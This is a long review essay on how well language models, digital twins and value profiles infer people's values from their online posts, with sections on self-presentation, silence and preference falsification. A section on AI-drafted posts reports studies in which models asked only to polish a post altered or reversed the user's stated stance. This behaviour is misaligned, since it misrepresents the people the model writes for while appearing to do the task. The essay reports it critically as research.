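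Di Cursi and colleagues found that as GPT-4 received more of a person's posts, its error sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same. Peters and Matz found that more posts made the models more accurate, but the two results may not conflict. Di Cursi and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only six people, while Peters and Matz averaged over 1,000. Peters and Matz also scored posts in batches of 20 and averaged the results, which cancels out some random error. Even in their study, most of the gain came well before the 200th post. A hundred more posts from Mara about the development would probably add little.

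Yes-or-no predictions have the same problem. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, 176 of 250 Facebook users counted as high in openness, so a program that called everyone open would be right 70% of the time. The team tested GPT-4 and four small models on essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments, and no set-up was reliable. Giving the models fuller descriptions of the traits made them more likely to say that a trait was present. The team recommends checking accuracy separately for people who have a trait and people who don't, because an overall figure can hide poor accuracy for one of the groups.

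### Interviews and long surveys

Posts contain fairly little information about a person, but researchers have also built digital twins from much richer material. These are language models that answer as a particular person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave a model the transcripts and had it predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

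Judging such predictions is tricky because people don't always give the same answer twice. One question was whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on parks and recreation. If Mara says "too little" today and "about right" in two weeks, no single prediction can match both answers. Twins running on GPT-4o matched people's answers 54% of the time, but when the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 72% of the time.

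Park and colleagues therefore divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. For parks, 0.54 divided by 0.72 gives 0.75. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the interview-based twins reached 0.83 over the whole survey. The original version of the study reported 85%, and *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that this does not mean the twins answered correctly 85% of the time.

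Dividing by consistency is fair, but the score still includes matches that come from guessing common answers. Twins built only from demographic details still scored 0.74, so a two-hour interview added about 0.09. The interview-based twins scored lowest, 0.66, on economic games, where people make decisions about money. That result is the closest to Mara's request.

Dividing by the retest correlation can also overstate the twins' accuracy when that accuracy is itself measured as a correlation. If each answer is a stable opinion plus random noise, even a twin that predicted the stable opinion perfectly would correlate with a single answer only at the square root of the retest correlation, so that square root is the fairer ceiling. For parks, the twins' correlation was 0.22 and the retest correlation was about 0.51. Dividing 0.22 by 0.51 gives 0.43, but dividing it by the square root of 0.51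 gives only 0.31.

Twin-2K-500, another large project, used surveys instead of interviews. Toubia and colleagues had 2,058 Americans answer about 500 questions each and reported an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 after dividing by how consistently participants repeated their own answers. Their scoring gives partial credit for near misses, so on a 1-to-7 scale, predicting 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.83.

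Partial credit makes high scores easy to get. Peng and colleagues used the same data for 164 new predictions and varied what the model knew about each person. Kinzinger and Hartmann report these results:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 |
| Nothing | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| The full survey history | 0.748 |

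Digital twins built from hundreds of a person's answers scored 0.014 higher than predictions made with no information about the person, and almost no higher than predictions made from demographics alone. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's own answers was about 0.20.

Newer models haven't clearly changed this. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several models on Twin-2K-500, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, about the same as in the original study, and two older DeepSeek models did best. Most correlations for individual questions were below 0.30, and in about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. The models worked from surveys, so the results don't establish how well a 2026 model would do with posts. Di Cursi and colleagues think newer proprietary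 models may do better than the ones they tested, especially with long texts.

Kinzinger and Hartmann got much better results from a long-running German survey. Their twins of 500 people reached 78.8% accuracy with Gemma 4 and a correlation of 0.59 with Qwen 3. One likely reason is that the predicted questions came from the same survey as the answers the twins had seen, so many of them probably covered similar topics. Consistent with this, Zhang and Ma found that a small set of relevant information predicted Big Five answers nearly as well as everything they had about a person, while demographics alone did worse. For Mara's $500, one earlier donation might therefore be more useful than a hundred posts about meadows.

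It isn't clear that turning all this material into a profile helps. Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins were more accurate when given a person's past answers than when given a written summary. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) found the opposite with two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, and 100 people from Twin-2K-500. Using a structured profile instead of the raw survey raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. The part describing what a person values and prefers accounted for most of the gain, adding 1.4 points on one model and 1.2 on the other. But that part also covered budgets and what people had said they would pay for things, and the gain came mostly from questions about prices, so it may have had little to do with values in Schwartz's sense.

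### Filling gaps with a typical person

When a model has little information about someone, it tends to fill the gaps with what is typical of their group. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins relied too much on demographic stereotypes, and that their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 predictions. Zhang and Ma explain that a model given only someone's age, say 65, may also infer their retirement status, health and income, because these tend to go together in its training data.

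Relying partly on group averages is sensible. If a profile correlates with the truth at 0.3 and puts someone two standard deviations above average, the best estimate of their true position is only 0.6 standard deviations above average. The rest of the estimate has to come from what people are generally like, and a group average is often better than nothing. But the result looks like information about one person. The errors also fall mostly on people who are unusual for their group, which matters a great deal if an employer or a visa officer acts on the profile.

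A program can guess Mara's party correctly and still be wrong about her values. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans put protecting nature ahead of helping homeless people, and her town is evenly split between the parties. A program that knew everyone's party and gave each person their party's majority answer would be right for 65% of people. If it had to guess each person's party and was right 80% of the time, it would be right about the value only 59% of the time. If the parties didn't differ on a value, knowing Mara's party wouldn't help the program guess her position on it.

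Park and colleagues' results for individual questions show a similar pattern. These are correlations between GPT-4o twins' answers and people's own answers about whether the country spends too much or too little on various things:

| Spending on | Correlation | Divided by people's retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving conditions for Black Americans | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| The environment | 0.51 | 0.69 |
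| Parks and recreation | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Roads | 0.14 | 0.24 |

A person's party is a strong clue to the first two answers and probably a much weaker one to the last two. The interviews may also have covered race more thoroughly than roads. Either way, a twin of Mara could correctly predict that she wants more spent on the environment but be unreliable in predicting her view on parks, even though both answers seem to be about green space.

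### Comparing value profiles with questionnaires

Direct tests of value profiles are harder to find. Besides Boyd and colleagues' word counts, there is Yun and colleagues' chatbot study, but it had only 20 participants, so its results are even less certain than those of the study of 33 people. A program that used only posts and matched Kimura's 0.47 for ratings by other people would do better than most of the personality studies above.

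An error in one score can also cause an error in another, because Yun and colleagues measured each value against the person's own average, which makes the 19 scores add up to zero. If the model rates self-direction too high, it must rate at least one other value too low. Its low scores for tradition may therefore partly result from its high scores for self-direction.

Another check is whether profiles predict something else. Epstein and colleagues mention that van der Meer and colleagues found that Reddit users with less similar profiles tended to disagree more. This suggests the profiles contain some information about people in general, but the same pattern could appear even if many individual profiles were wrong.

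Measured accuracy also depends on which scores researchers correlate. They can compare the program's ranking of all 19 values for one person with that person's own ranking, or they can take one value and check whether the people the program scores high on it also score themselves high. Zhang and Ma made both comparisons for their twins, and the correlations within a person were consistently higher.

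For values, the comparison within a person is especially easy to do well on, because most people rank their values in a broadly similar order. A program could give everyone that order and look accurate without reading anything they wrote. Mara's assistant needs to know how she differs from other people. To test whether a program can detect such differences, researchers would have to compare people one value at a time, in a sample of at least a few hundred, and check whether the program is more accurate than a guess based on age, sex and political party.

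## How people present themselves to different audiences

Even a program that understood all of Mara's posts would be reading what she wrote for the people she expected to see it. She might describe the development differently to her sister, her boss and the neighbour whose garden backs onto the site, and mean what she said each time.

### Performances and audiences

The sociologist Erving Goffman compared social life to theatre in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), the classic account of how people present themselves to others. People usually have some reason to influence the impression they make, because it affects how others treat them. Goffman called this a performance, but didn't mean it had to be false or even deliberate. Some people calculate the effect they want, and others just act as their job or background requires.

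The values people express are part of how they present themselves. According to Goffman, people keep an encounter running smoothly by hiding what they want behind values that everyone present will at least pay lip service to. They settle on a "working consensus" about whose claims to leave unchallenged for now, and its content changes with the setting. If Mara tells a public meeting that a development would be bad for the town's children, she may have picked that argument because nobody in the room could object to it.

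People also tend to present an idealised version of themselves. When they can't meet two standards at once, they often break the one they can hide breaking. Goffman gives the example of attendants on a mental ward who had to keep order without hitting patients. Visitors would notice disorder, so attendants might choke an unruly patient with a wet towel, which left no marks. Someone judging by appearances would have concluded that the attendants kept order and treated patients gently.

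People try to keep their audiences apart so they can perform differently for each one. Goffman calls this audience segregation. He quotes the psychologist William James, who thought a person has a separate social self for each group whose opinion matters to him. James's example is a boy who is demure with his parents and swears like a pirate with his friends.

Goffman drew on both research and colourful memoirs, and he offered his framework for others to test. It is a good source of hypotheses about Mara, but it includes no estimates of how large these effects are.

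### The imagined audience

Audience segregation is much harder online. *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately* (Marwick and boyd, 2010) describes how Twitter, now X, merges audiences that people would normally keep apart, which is usually called context collapse. One post by Mara about the council can reach her friends, her mother, her employer and the developer, and she can't adjust it for each of them.

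Someone who posts publicly doesn't know who will read the post. Some of her followers won't see it, and a repost can show it to strangers. So she writes for an imagined audience, the readers she has in mind, who may be quite different from the real ones.

Marwick and boyd asked Twitter users whom they wrote for and received 226 replies from 181 people. Many said they wrote for friends, while people with large followings tended to say fans. Some pictured an ideal reader who resembled themselves, such as "a fellow nerd", and one replied that it depended on the tweet. Others said they wrote only for themselves, and a few thought writing for an audience was inauthentic. Marwick and boyd doubt that anyone can ignore the audience completely. They recruited partly through their own followers and partly from the most-followed accounts, so the replies show a range of attitudes but not how common each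 one is.

Two people with the same values could leave very different posts because one imagines her friends reading them and the other imagines her boss. Software that reads only the posts would give them different profiles. Marwick and boyd note that people avoid many topics on Twitter because it is public, and some of this avoidance comes from fear of disapproval.

### Idealised or real?

The idealised virtual-identity hypothesis is that people perform for an audience, so their profiles mostly show who they would like to be. The rival extended real-life hypothesis is that people behave on social networks much as they do in the rest of their social lives, so their real personality comes through. Friends who can comment on a profile also make it harder to invent a new self. *Do Instagram Profiles Accurately Portray Personality?* (Harris and Bardey, 2019) reviews work on both sides, including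 a 2010 study by Back and colleagues that supports the extended real-life hypothesis.

Back and colleagues saved the profiles of 236 people aged 17 to 22, of whom 133 used Facebook in the United States and 103 used similar networks in Germany. They did this before mentioning social networks to the participants, so that nobody could edit their profile first. Participants described their Big Five traits as they were and as they would ideally like them to be. Four friends of each American participant also described that person's traits. Nine or ten student assistants rated each participant from the profile.

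| Trait | Average observer and actual personality | Single observer and actual personality | Average observer and ideal self, adjusted for actual personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.27 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The last column needs the adjustment because people's ideals partly resemble what they are already like. For openness, observers' ratings correlated with the ideal self at 0.24. But the ideal self correlated with actual personality at 0.33, and actual personality correlated with the ratings at 0.41, so some of that 0.24 would appear even if nobody idealised anything. Removing it gives:

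(0.24 − 0.41 × 0.33) / √((1 − 0.41²)(1 − 0.33²)) ≈ 0.12

This is slightly above the table's 0.11 because the inputs here are rounded. None of the figures in the last column differed reliably from zero, while observers' average ratings matched actual personality to some extent for every trait except neuroticism. Back and colleagues concluded that people were not using their profiles to promote an idealised identity.

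That conclusion is a bit too strong. With 236 people, an estimate of 0.11 is compatible with a true figure as high as about 0.23. Correlations also can't detect idealisation that everyone does equally. The study covered young people on early social networks, whose profiles included photos and messages from friends. It measured traits rather than values, and people may well idealise their values more.

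Harris and Bardey reached the opposite conclusion about Instagram, but on much weaker evidence. They asked 65 people to rate the personalities of four women from their Instagram accounts, and the ratings differed from the women's ratings of themselves. Four accounts are too few to test whether observers can tell people apart. They also assumed that the observers' impressions reflected the women's ideal selves, without asking the women what they would like to be, so the observers may have been wrong. One useful finding is that observers tended to credit the owners of attractive accounts with attractive personalities.

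Using language models on Facebook updates, Peters and Matz later found correlations of around 0.3, close to what the student observers achieved in Back and colleagues' study. Peters and Matz didn't test for idealisation, though, so it remains unclear how much people flatter themselves online.

### A profile for each relationship

Under both hypotheses, a person has one real self that a profile can match or miss. Value Faces, a system built by Koo and colleagues, instead uses a person's private chats to produce a separate value profile for each relationship. Eighteen people, half of them under 20, gave it 79 chat logs with friends, relatives, colleagues and groups.

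The first test checked whether the profiles differed enough to tell the relationships apart. A program averaged the value scores from 70% of the conversations in each chat. It then took conversations it hadn't used and assigned each to the chat with the most similar profile. It was right 36.8% of the time, compared with 23.0% for guessing, and it beat chance for 16 of the 18 people.

Koo and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.00. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so guessing, which is right 23% of the time, has odds of 0.23/0.77, or 0.30. Doubling that gives 0.60, which means being right about 37% of the time. The relationships detectably affected the values people expressed, but most conversations were still matched to the wrong chat.

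The second test compared the profiles with participants' own impressions. Before seeing any results, participants rated how much they agreed with statements, for example that they showed more benevolence to one person than to another. The odds of stronger agreement rose by a factor of 1.78 for each standard deviation of difference the system had found. When neutral answers were excluded, participants' answers matched the direction of the system's finding 71.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The statements covered only the largest differences the system had found for each person, so the figure may not hold for subtler ones. Participants also chose which chats to share, and some people in the pilot sessions had held back sensitive ones.

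Some of the differences in scores came from the purpose of the chat. One man scored high on achievement in a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible. Another scored higher on power and lower on benevolence in the group project he led than in one he didn't lead. A woman scored low on self-direction in chats with her parents, which she linked to how often she apologised to them. These scores changed for three different reasons, and only the last is clearly about how someone behaves towards particular people.

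Koo and colleagues don't treat any of the profiles as more authentic than the others. This seems right for the boy in James's example, who isn't lying to either his parents or his friends. But the profiles may not be equally useful for every decision. If Mara wants to give her money away quietly, what she has told her sister about charity probably matters more than what she has told the whole town. What she has told the town may matter too if the donation will carry her name in the local paper.

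A profile built only from public posts shows how a person presents herself in public, and adding more posts won't show how she presents herself elsewhere. Suppose half the variation in people's public scores for protecting nature comes from how much they care about it in general, and half from how much they exaggerate or understate that concern in public, and that the two are unrelated. Even with unlimited posts, the scores would correlate with people's general concern at only about 0.71 (1/√2). Averaging many posts removes random error, but not a person's consistent tendency to exaggerate or understate her concern in public.

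One participant in Koo and colleagues' study suggested comparing several profiles. She thought the values that changed between her relationships described how she treated different people, while those that stayed the same described her. The idea is sensible, but nobody can make that comparison with public posts alone.

### Writing for AI systems

Some people now write online partly for AI systems to read. Developers train language models on text from the web, so an essay posted today may influence what later models know and how well they can imitate its author. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *You Should Write More Online* that people who don't write are erasing their "facts, values, preferences, goals, identity" from future models. He would pay to have his website included in training data, and he publishes code with detailed explanations so that models will suit his purposes better.

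Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs* mentions the economist Tyler Cowen as another example and explains the blogger Scott Alexander's doubts about writing for AIs. If Alexander wrote a good argument for atheism, the AI company's later training would probably still determine the model's output on religion. Without that training, one essay would barely affect a model that averaged all the text it was trained on, and a model that could reason about the question better than Alexander wouldn't benefit from it.

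Alexander has no practical objection to helping a model imitate him, but the idea gives him the creeps. He also doubts that writing can identify one person precisely, since many people share a similar style and opinions. And he wonders why having one's values counted should take a whole writing career when a short list of moral opinions might do.

His last point applies to Mara, who could write down how she wants her $500 divided. Whether such a statement is better evidence than her ordinary posts depends on a distinction Goffman draws in the 1959 edition of his book, between the expression a person gives and the expression she gives off. The first consists mainly of words she uses to convey something. The second is whatever others treat as a symptom of what she is like. Value profiles mostly use the second kind. Mara meant to complain about the council, and the software treats her complaint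 as a sign of her values. Once she writes in order to be profiled, her values become part of what she means to convey.

A person describing her own values can mention ones that nothing currently threatens, say which values she would give up for others, and explain her jokes. But she can also leave out whatever is unflattering and describe herself as the person she would like to be.

Which effect is larger probably depends on what the reader will do with the text. If an assistant will spend Mara's money according to what she writes, misleading it would waste that money. A visa applicant or job candidate has a strong reason to sound agreeable, so the same statement from them deserves less weight. Once applicants know that officials read their profiles, they write even their everyday posts partly for those officials. If Mara publishes her statement instead of sending it to the assistant privately,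 context collapse returns, because her neighbours can read it too.

### Posts that AI has drafted or polished

Some posts aren't entirely in their author's words. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to write or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. One set of originals was old Twitter posts that people had labelled as for or against a topic. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as to improve a post or make it more engaging, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning.

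Five classifiers together scored each post from 0 (against the topic) to 1 (in favour). The models mostly shifted opinions in similar directions, for example towards feminism and gun control. In the main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, because few users would post them. But these changes are the easiest to interpret, so the table gives the share of Twitter posts that changed sides for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, and for the smaller Gemma 3 12B.

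| Topic | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 18.8% | 0.9% | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 14.9% | 0.6% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
| Abortion | 5.6% | 0.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% |
| Donald Trump | 3.6% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 7.9% |
| Atheism | 3.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 19.3% |

Some of the changes reverse the original post's position. One person had posted that everyone knows "#AbortionIsMurder", and a small Llama model's improved version ended with "#ProChoice". Another had mocked alarm about melting ice with the tag "#climatechangehoax", and a model rewrote the post as a sincere warning tagged "#ClimateAction".

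The exact percentages are less certain because the classifiers labeled only about 87% of the original Twitter posts correctly, and they may tend to mistake a cheerful tone for support. Still, several of the gaps between the two directions are too large to be explained by random errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest involving human participants in future work.

People could catch changes that AI makes to their writing before they post it, but they often don't check carefully. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote a version of each, working from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph. People could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they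 changed it only 23% of the time. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved.

On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident than their own paragraphs did. They also made writers seem more hopeful, less angry and better educated. Giving the model a full paragraph to work from reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it.

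The AI versions were not clearly less accurate. Writers preferred them 63% of the time, and in just over half of those cases they said the AI version reflected their opinion better. Someone who writes hesitantly may hold a firm view. But most writers disliked the idea of AI making them seem more extreme. In a follow-up with 669 people, warnings about such effects didn't reliably change how often participants edited or preferred the AI text. Selecting drafts that a program predicted would preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity by 55%, but people liked those drafts less.

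A worse problem for value profiles may be that AI makes people seem more alike. In Röttger and colleagues' study, apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs sounded unconfident, but only by about 3 for those who already sounded confident. If the same happens with values, AI-polished posts would make it harder to tell how Mara differs from other people.

AI doesn't always make opinions stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Heavy users produced nearly 70% more essays that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use it, so those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more. The task may also explain why Röttger and colleagues got a different result, since their models always started from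 an opinion the writer had given.

Asking a model only for corrections may not be safe either. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models edit 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, and even the grammar edits changed the meaning. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. The corrected version dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce them efficiently.

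Writing with AI can also change the writer's own opinions. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which biased suggestions shifted the writers' attitudes. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) also cites experimental evidence that writing with AI can change what people believe afterwards. A profile based on Mara's polished posts could therefore be wrong when she publishes them but become more accurate later if she comes to agree with the edits.

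## What people withhold or misstate under social pressure

Suppose the town also wants to open a homeless shelter on Mara's street. She supports it, but most of her neighbours don't. When the shelter comes up in the neighbourhood's online group, she can keep the peace by saying nothing or by writing "Wrong place for it".

People who fear how others will react may say nothing, which is called self-silencing, or misstate their preferences, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* defines the latter as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one, the preference a person would express without social pressure.

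Withholding a view and misstating it mislead a reader in different ways. If Mara stays silent, her posts contain no evidence of what she thinks about the shelter, and a program may assume that she holds an average view or that the neighbours who did post represent the whole street. If she writes "Wrong place for it" without believing it, the program has false evidence. Repeating it in five posts would make the profile look more certain but no more accurate.

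### Who stays silent

In 1974 Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people keep quiet when they think they are in the minority, because they fear isolation. Their view then looks even rarer, so more of the people who hold it keep quiet. She called this the spiral of silence.

For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) surveyed members of political forums on Reddit, since reading posts can't reveal unposted opinions. Participants picked topics that suited their forum, such as abortion or military spending, and chose a side. They said how much most members would agree with them, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to post their view from their main account if nobody else had. The final analysis covered 439 answers from 58 people in 12 forums, and excluded any view that the participant thought the forum shouldn't allow.

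People were likely to post their view only 27.9% of the time when they thought the majority didn't share it, and about half the time when they thought the majority did. The paper gives the second figure as both 47.2% and 52.8%, which add up to 100%, so one is probably the share who were unlikely to post.

Participants were more willing to post a view if they held it strongly or posted often. They were also more willing to post minority views in forums they considered diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more submissions. A questionnaire about people's general tendency to censor themselves didn't reliably predict their answers, though 58 people are too few to rule out a link. Participants reported only what they would do in an imagined situation, and the correlations don't establish that diversity or moderation caused the differences.

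Participants were more willing to reveal minority views through anonymous upvotes than through posts. They would probably upvote 65.4% of the minority views they held, including about half of those they wouldn't post. But a person reading Mara's posts can't see what she has upvoted.

People also stay silent for other reasons. In *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025), moderates seemed less interested in the issues and less engaged with social media. Y94's *Study Finds A Small Minority Dominates Online Political Debates* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities to discuss politics for four weeks. Those who stayed quiet saw the discussions as more toxic than active members did, and payments of up to $40 barely increased participation. People who find an argument unpleasant may avoid it even if everyone there agrees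 with them.

### A few people write most of the posts

Most people don't discuss the news in public in a given week. In a survey of 5,393 American adults between July and December 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 26% had publicly posted, shared or commented on news online in the past seven days, while 56% had chatted about it or shared it privately. In a separate Pew survey in September 2025, the figures were 23% and 46%.

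Political posting is even more concentrated. According to Slashdot's *Are a Few People Ruining the Internet For the Rest of Us?*, Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel report that 10% of users produce roughly 97% of political tweets. Pew Research Center (2019) found that, among American adults with public Twitter accounts, 6% wrote 73% of the tweets that mentioned national politics. In the experiment with 520 people, 331 posted at least once, but a handful wrote most of the 5,819 comments. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025) compared comments on six kinds of news and found that a small group dominated the political comments most.

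This limits how widely the accuracy figures for profiles apply. Di Cursi and colleagues, for example, tested only Facebook users who had written at least 25 posts. People who never post leave little to build a profile from, and people who post a lot may differ from the rest in the very traits a profile is supposed to measure.

### What posters reveal about everyone else

Suppose 30% of the people in Mara's town oppose the housing development and 70% support it. Opponents are angry, so each has a 0.4 chance of posting about it. Supporters are mostly busy with other things, so each has a 0.1 chance.

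| View | Share of town | Chance of posting | Post | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 30% | 0.4 | 12% | 18% |
| Support | 70% | 0.1 | 7% | 63% |
| Total | 100% | | 19% | 81% |

Opponents make up about 63% (12/19) of the people who post but only about 22% (18/81) of those who don't. A reader would see a clear majority against a plan that most of the town supports, even though everyone who posted was honest. Counting posts instead of people can make the distortion worse. If each opponent who posts writes ten times and each supporter twice, opponents write about 90% of the posts.

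A reader who knew the posting rates could correct for this. Opponents outnumber supporters 12 to 7 among posters, but they are four times as likely to post. Dividing the 12 opponents by four gives 3 to 7, which is the true split. A reader who thought opponents were only twice as likely to post would get 6 to 7 and conclude that 46% of the town was opposed. The reader can't tell from the posts which ratio is right, so somebody has to ask the people who didn't post.

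There is also no standard correction, because the louder side can be the minority or the majority. In this example, strong feelings make a minority louder, but in the forums that Zhao and colleagues studied, people who felt outnumbered posted less. If 40% of a forum's members held a view, knew they were outnumbered and posted at the rates participants gave, their view would make up only 26% to 28% of the comments. On r/politics, 74.4% of the content that members shared leaned liberal, compared with 58.6% of active members. The minority's silence may explain part of that gap, but liberals may also be more enthusiastic about posting links.

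### Saying something different in public

The cases so far have involved people who told the truth in their posts. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) tested whether people change what they say when others may find out.

In the original experiment, students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects, such as removing Confederate statues or paying reparations for slavery. Braghieri promised one group complete anonymity. The other group received no such promise, and their survey included hints that other students might see their answers with their names attached.

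According to a 2021 draft by Braghieri, answers in the public group were on average 0.24 standard deviations closer than private answers to what students considered socially acceptable on campus. If the answers follow a bell curve, this modest shift puts the average public answer further in the acceptable direction than about 59% of private ones. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals did, so the gap between the two groups was one and a half times as large in private as in public.

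The loss of information was bigger than that shift might suggest. Braghieri couldn't observe students' true opinions, so he measured how much their answers revealed about two things that should be related to those opinions: their demographic characteristics and their behaviour in tasks with real incentives. His measure, mutual information, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It was 25% to 50% lower for public answers than for private ones. The published version added a second campus, in San Diego. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* gives the range as 30% to 50%. Even a reader who understood the pressure perfectly would therefore learn much less from the public answers, though these figures don't mean that up to half of them were false.

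Braghieri's model helps to explain how a small average shift can lose so much. In the model, what a person gains from a statement is:

(how much she cares about approval) × (how sensitive the topic is) × (the share of the audience that will hear) × (how acceptable her view seems to them) − (the cost of misrepresenting her view)

If everyone cares equally about approval, a reader may be able to undo the exaggeration. If every student adds two points to their support for a policy, the reader can subtract two and recover each opinion exactly. But if half the students add four points and half add nothing, a public 7 could be an honest 7 or an inflated 3. If both are equally common, the reader's best estimate is 5, which is wrong for every student who answered 7. Braghieri calls this scrambling. Readers also lose information through pooling, when people with different opinions all give the same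 acceptable answer.

Morales and Samahita studied both misstatement and silence in two online experiments with 3,152 Americans in 2021 and 2023. They asked whether trans women should be able to compete in women's sports and whether people are too sensitive about race. They also asked for permission to publish the answer on Twitter under the participant's name. They never expected to obtain the names, but participants had reason to take the request seriously.

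People who knew when they gave their opinion that it might be published leaned further left on average, and independents accounted for most of the change. People with progressive views were also more willing to publish. The published opinions would therefore have leaned left both because some people changed their answers and because others kept theirs private. Reading about people who had lost their jobs over social media posts had weak effects that weren't statistically significant. Hearing that many earlier participants had agreed to publish their opinions made people more willing to publish theirs.

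The direction of these effects depends on place and time. Both studies took place where liberal views were more acceptable. On Mara's street, people feel pressure to oppose a homeless shelter, so a program that learned its corrections from Californian students could easily correct its reading of her posts in the wrong direction.

### Estimating private opinion with lists

A list experiment tries to measure what people think without making anyone admit to it. Researchers split people at random into two groups. One group sees three statements, such as that class size affects how much students learn. The other group sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement. The researchers can't tell which statements a person agrees with unless that person agrees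 with all of them or none.

The think tank Populace used this method on 64 statements for Populace's *Social Pressure Index* (2024), with a main sample of 7,144 American adults. It also asked about the same statements directly and treated the difference as the gap between public and private opinion. These are some of the largest gaps, with a few others for comparison:

| Statement | Agree when asked directly | Agree in list experiment |
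|---|---|---|
| We live in a mostly fair society | 37% | 7% |
| The government should close the US–Mexico border | 52% | 33% |
| I trust the government to tell me the truth | 22% | 4% |
| I trust the media to tell me the truth | 24% | 7% |
| The country is headed in the wrong direction | 65% | 69% |
| Legal immigrants do more to help the country than hurt it | 64% | 64% |
| The Holocaust is a myth | 6% | 1% |

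In the same survey, 61% said they had avoided saying things they believed in the past year because others might find them offensive. Populace surveyed about 3,000 people in 2025, and 63% admitted withholding their true beliefs. *Todd Rose knows your private opinions* (Weigel, 2025) reports that 47% publicly supported DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, but only 37% supported it privately.

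These estimates are much noisier than ordinary poll results. Suppose 22% of a population trusts the government and researchers survey 1,000 people. A direct question has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. In a list experiment, only 500 people see each list, and most of the variation in their counts comes from the other three statements. If half of people agree with each of those, independently of the rest, the margin is about 11 points. The researchers would need about 19 times as many people to match the direct question's margin of error.

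Populace gives a margin of 1.2 points for its main sample, which is about right for a direct question. On the same assumptions, a list estimate from all 7,144 people would have a margin of about 4 points. The ten-point gap on DOGE came from a smaller sample and could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. Estimates for subgroups are noisier still, but they matter because a small overall gap can hide larger ones. On whether the US is doing too much for Ukraine, the overall figures were 43% in public and 41% in private, but Democrats went from 30% to 13% and independents from 44% to 60%.

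Noise alone can't produce a 30-point gap, but list estimates can be wrong for other reasons. Someone who agrees with all four statements reveals her answer to the sensitive one if she reports four, so she may report three instead. Careless respondents who answer "two" to every list add nothing to the difference between the groups, which makes the sensitive view look rarer. Those who pick a number at random push the estimate up, because the longer list has a higher maximum. If a tenth of people did this, they would add about five points.

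Some of Populace's results are hard to explain by social pressure. Respondents generally didn't think that most Americans trusted the government, so it isn't clear why so many would pretend to trust it. Among younger Americans, 11% questioned the Holocaust when asked directly, and almost none did in the list experiment. Populace suggests that they may feel pressure to question it, but it seems more likely that some of them answered the direct question carelessly or as a joke.

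*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments. According to PoliSciData's summary, it found that the bias is often below ten points and sometimes negligible. A 30-point gap is therefore a reason to check the method before concluding that most people who call society fair are hiding what they think.

Even a perfect list experiment can only measure opinion across a group. It could estimate how many of Mara's neighbours secretly support the shelter, but not whether Mara does.

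### Correcting for social pressure

Readers often know that people don't say exactly what they think. Anyone who reads many letters of recommendation learns to discount the praise. Participants in Morales and Samahita's experiments correctly expected that the opinions people were willing to publish would be further left than opinion overall.

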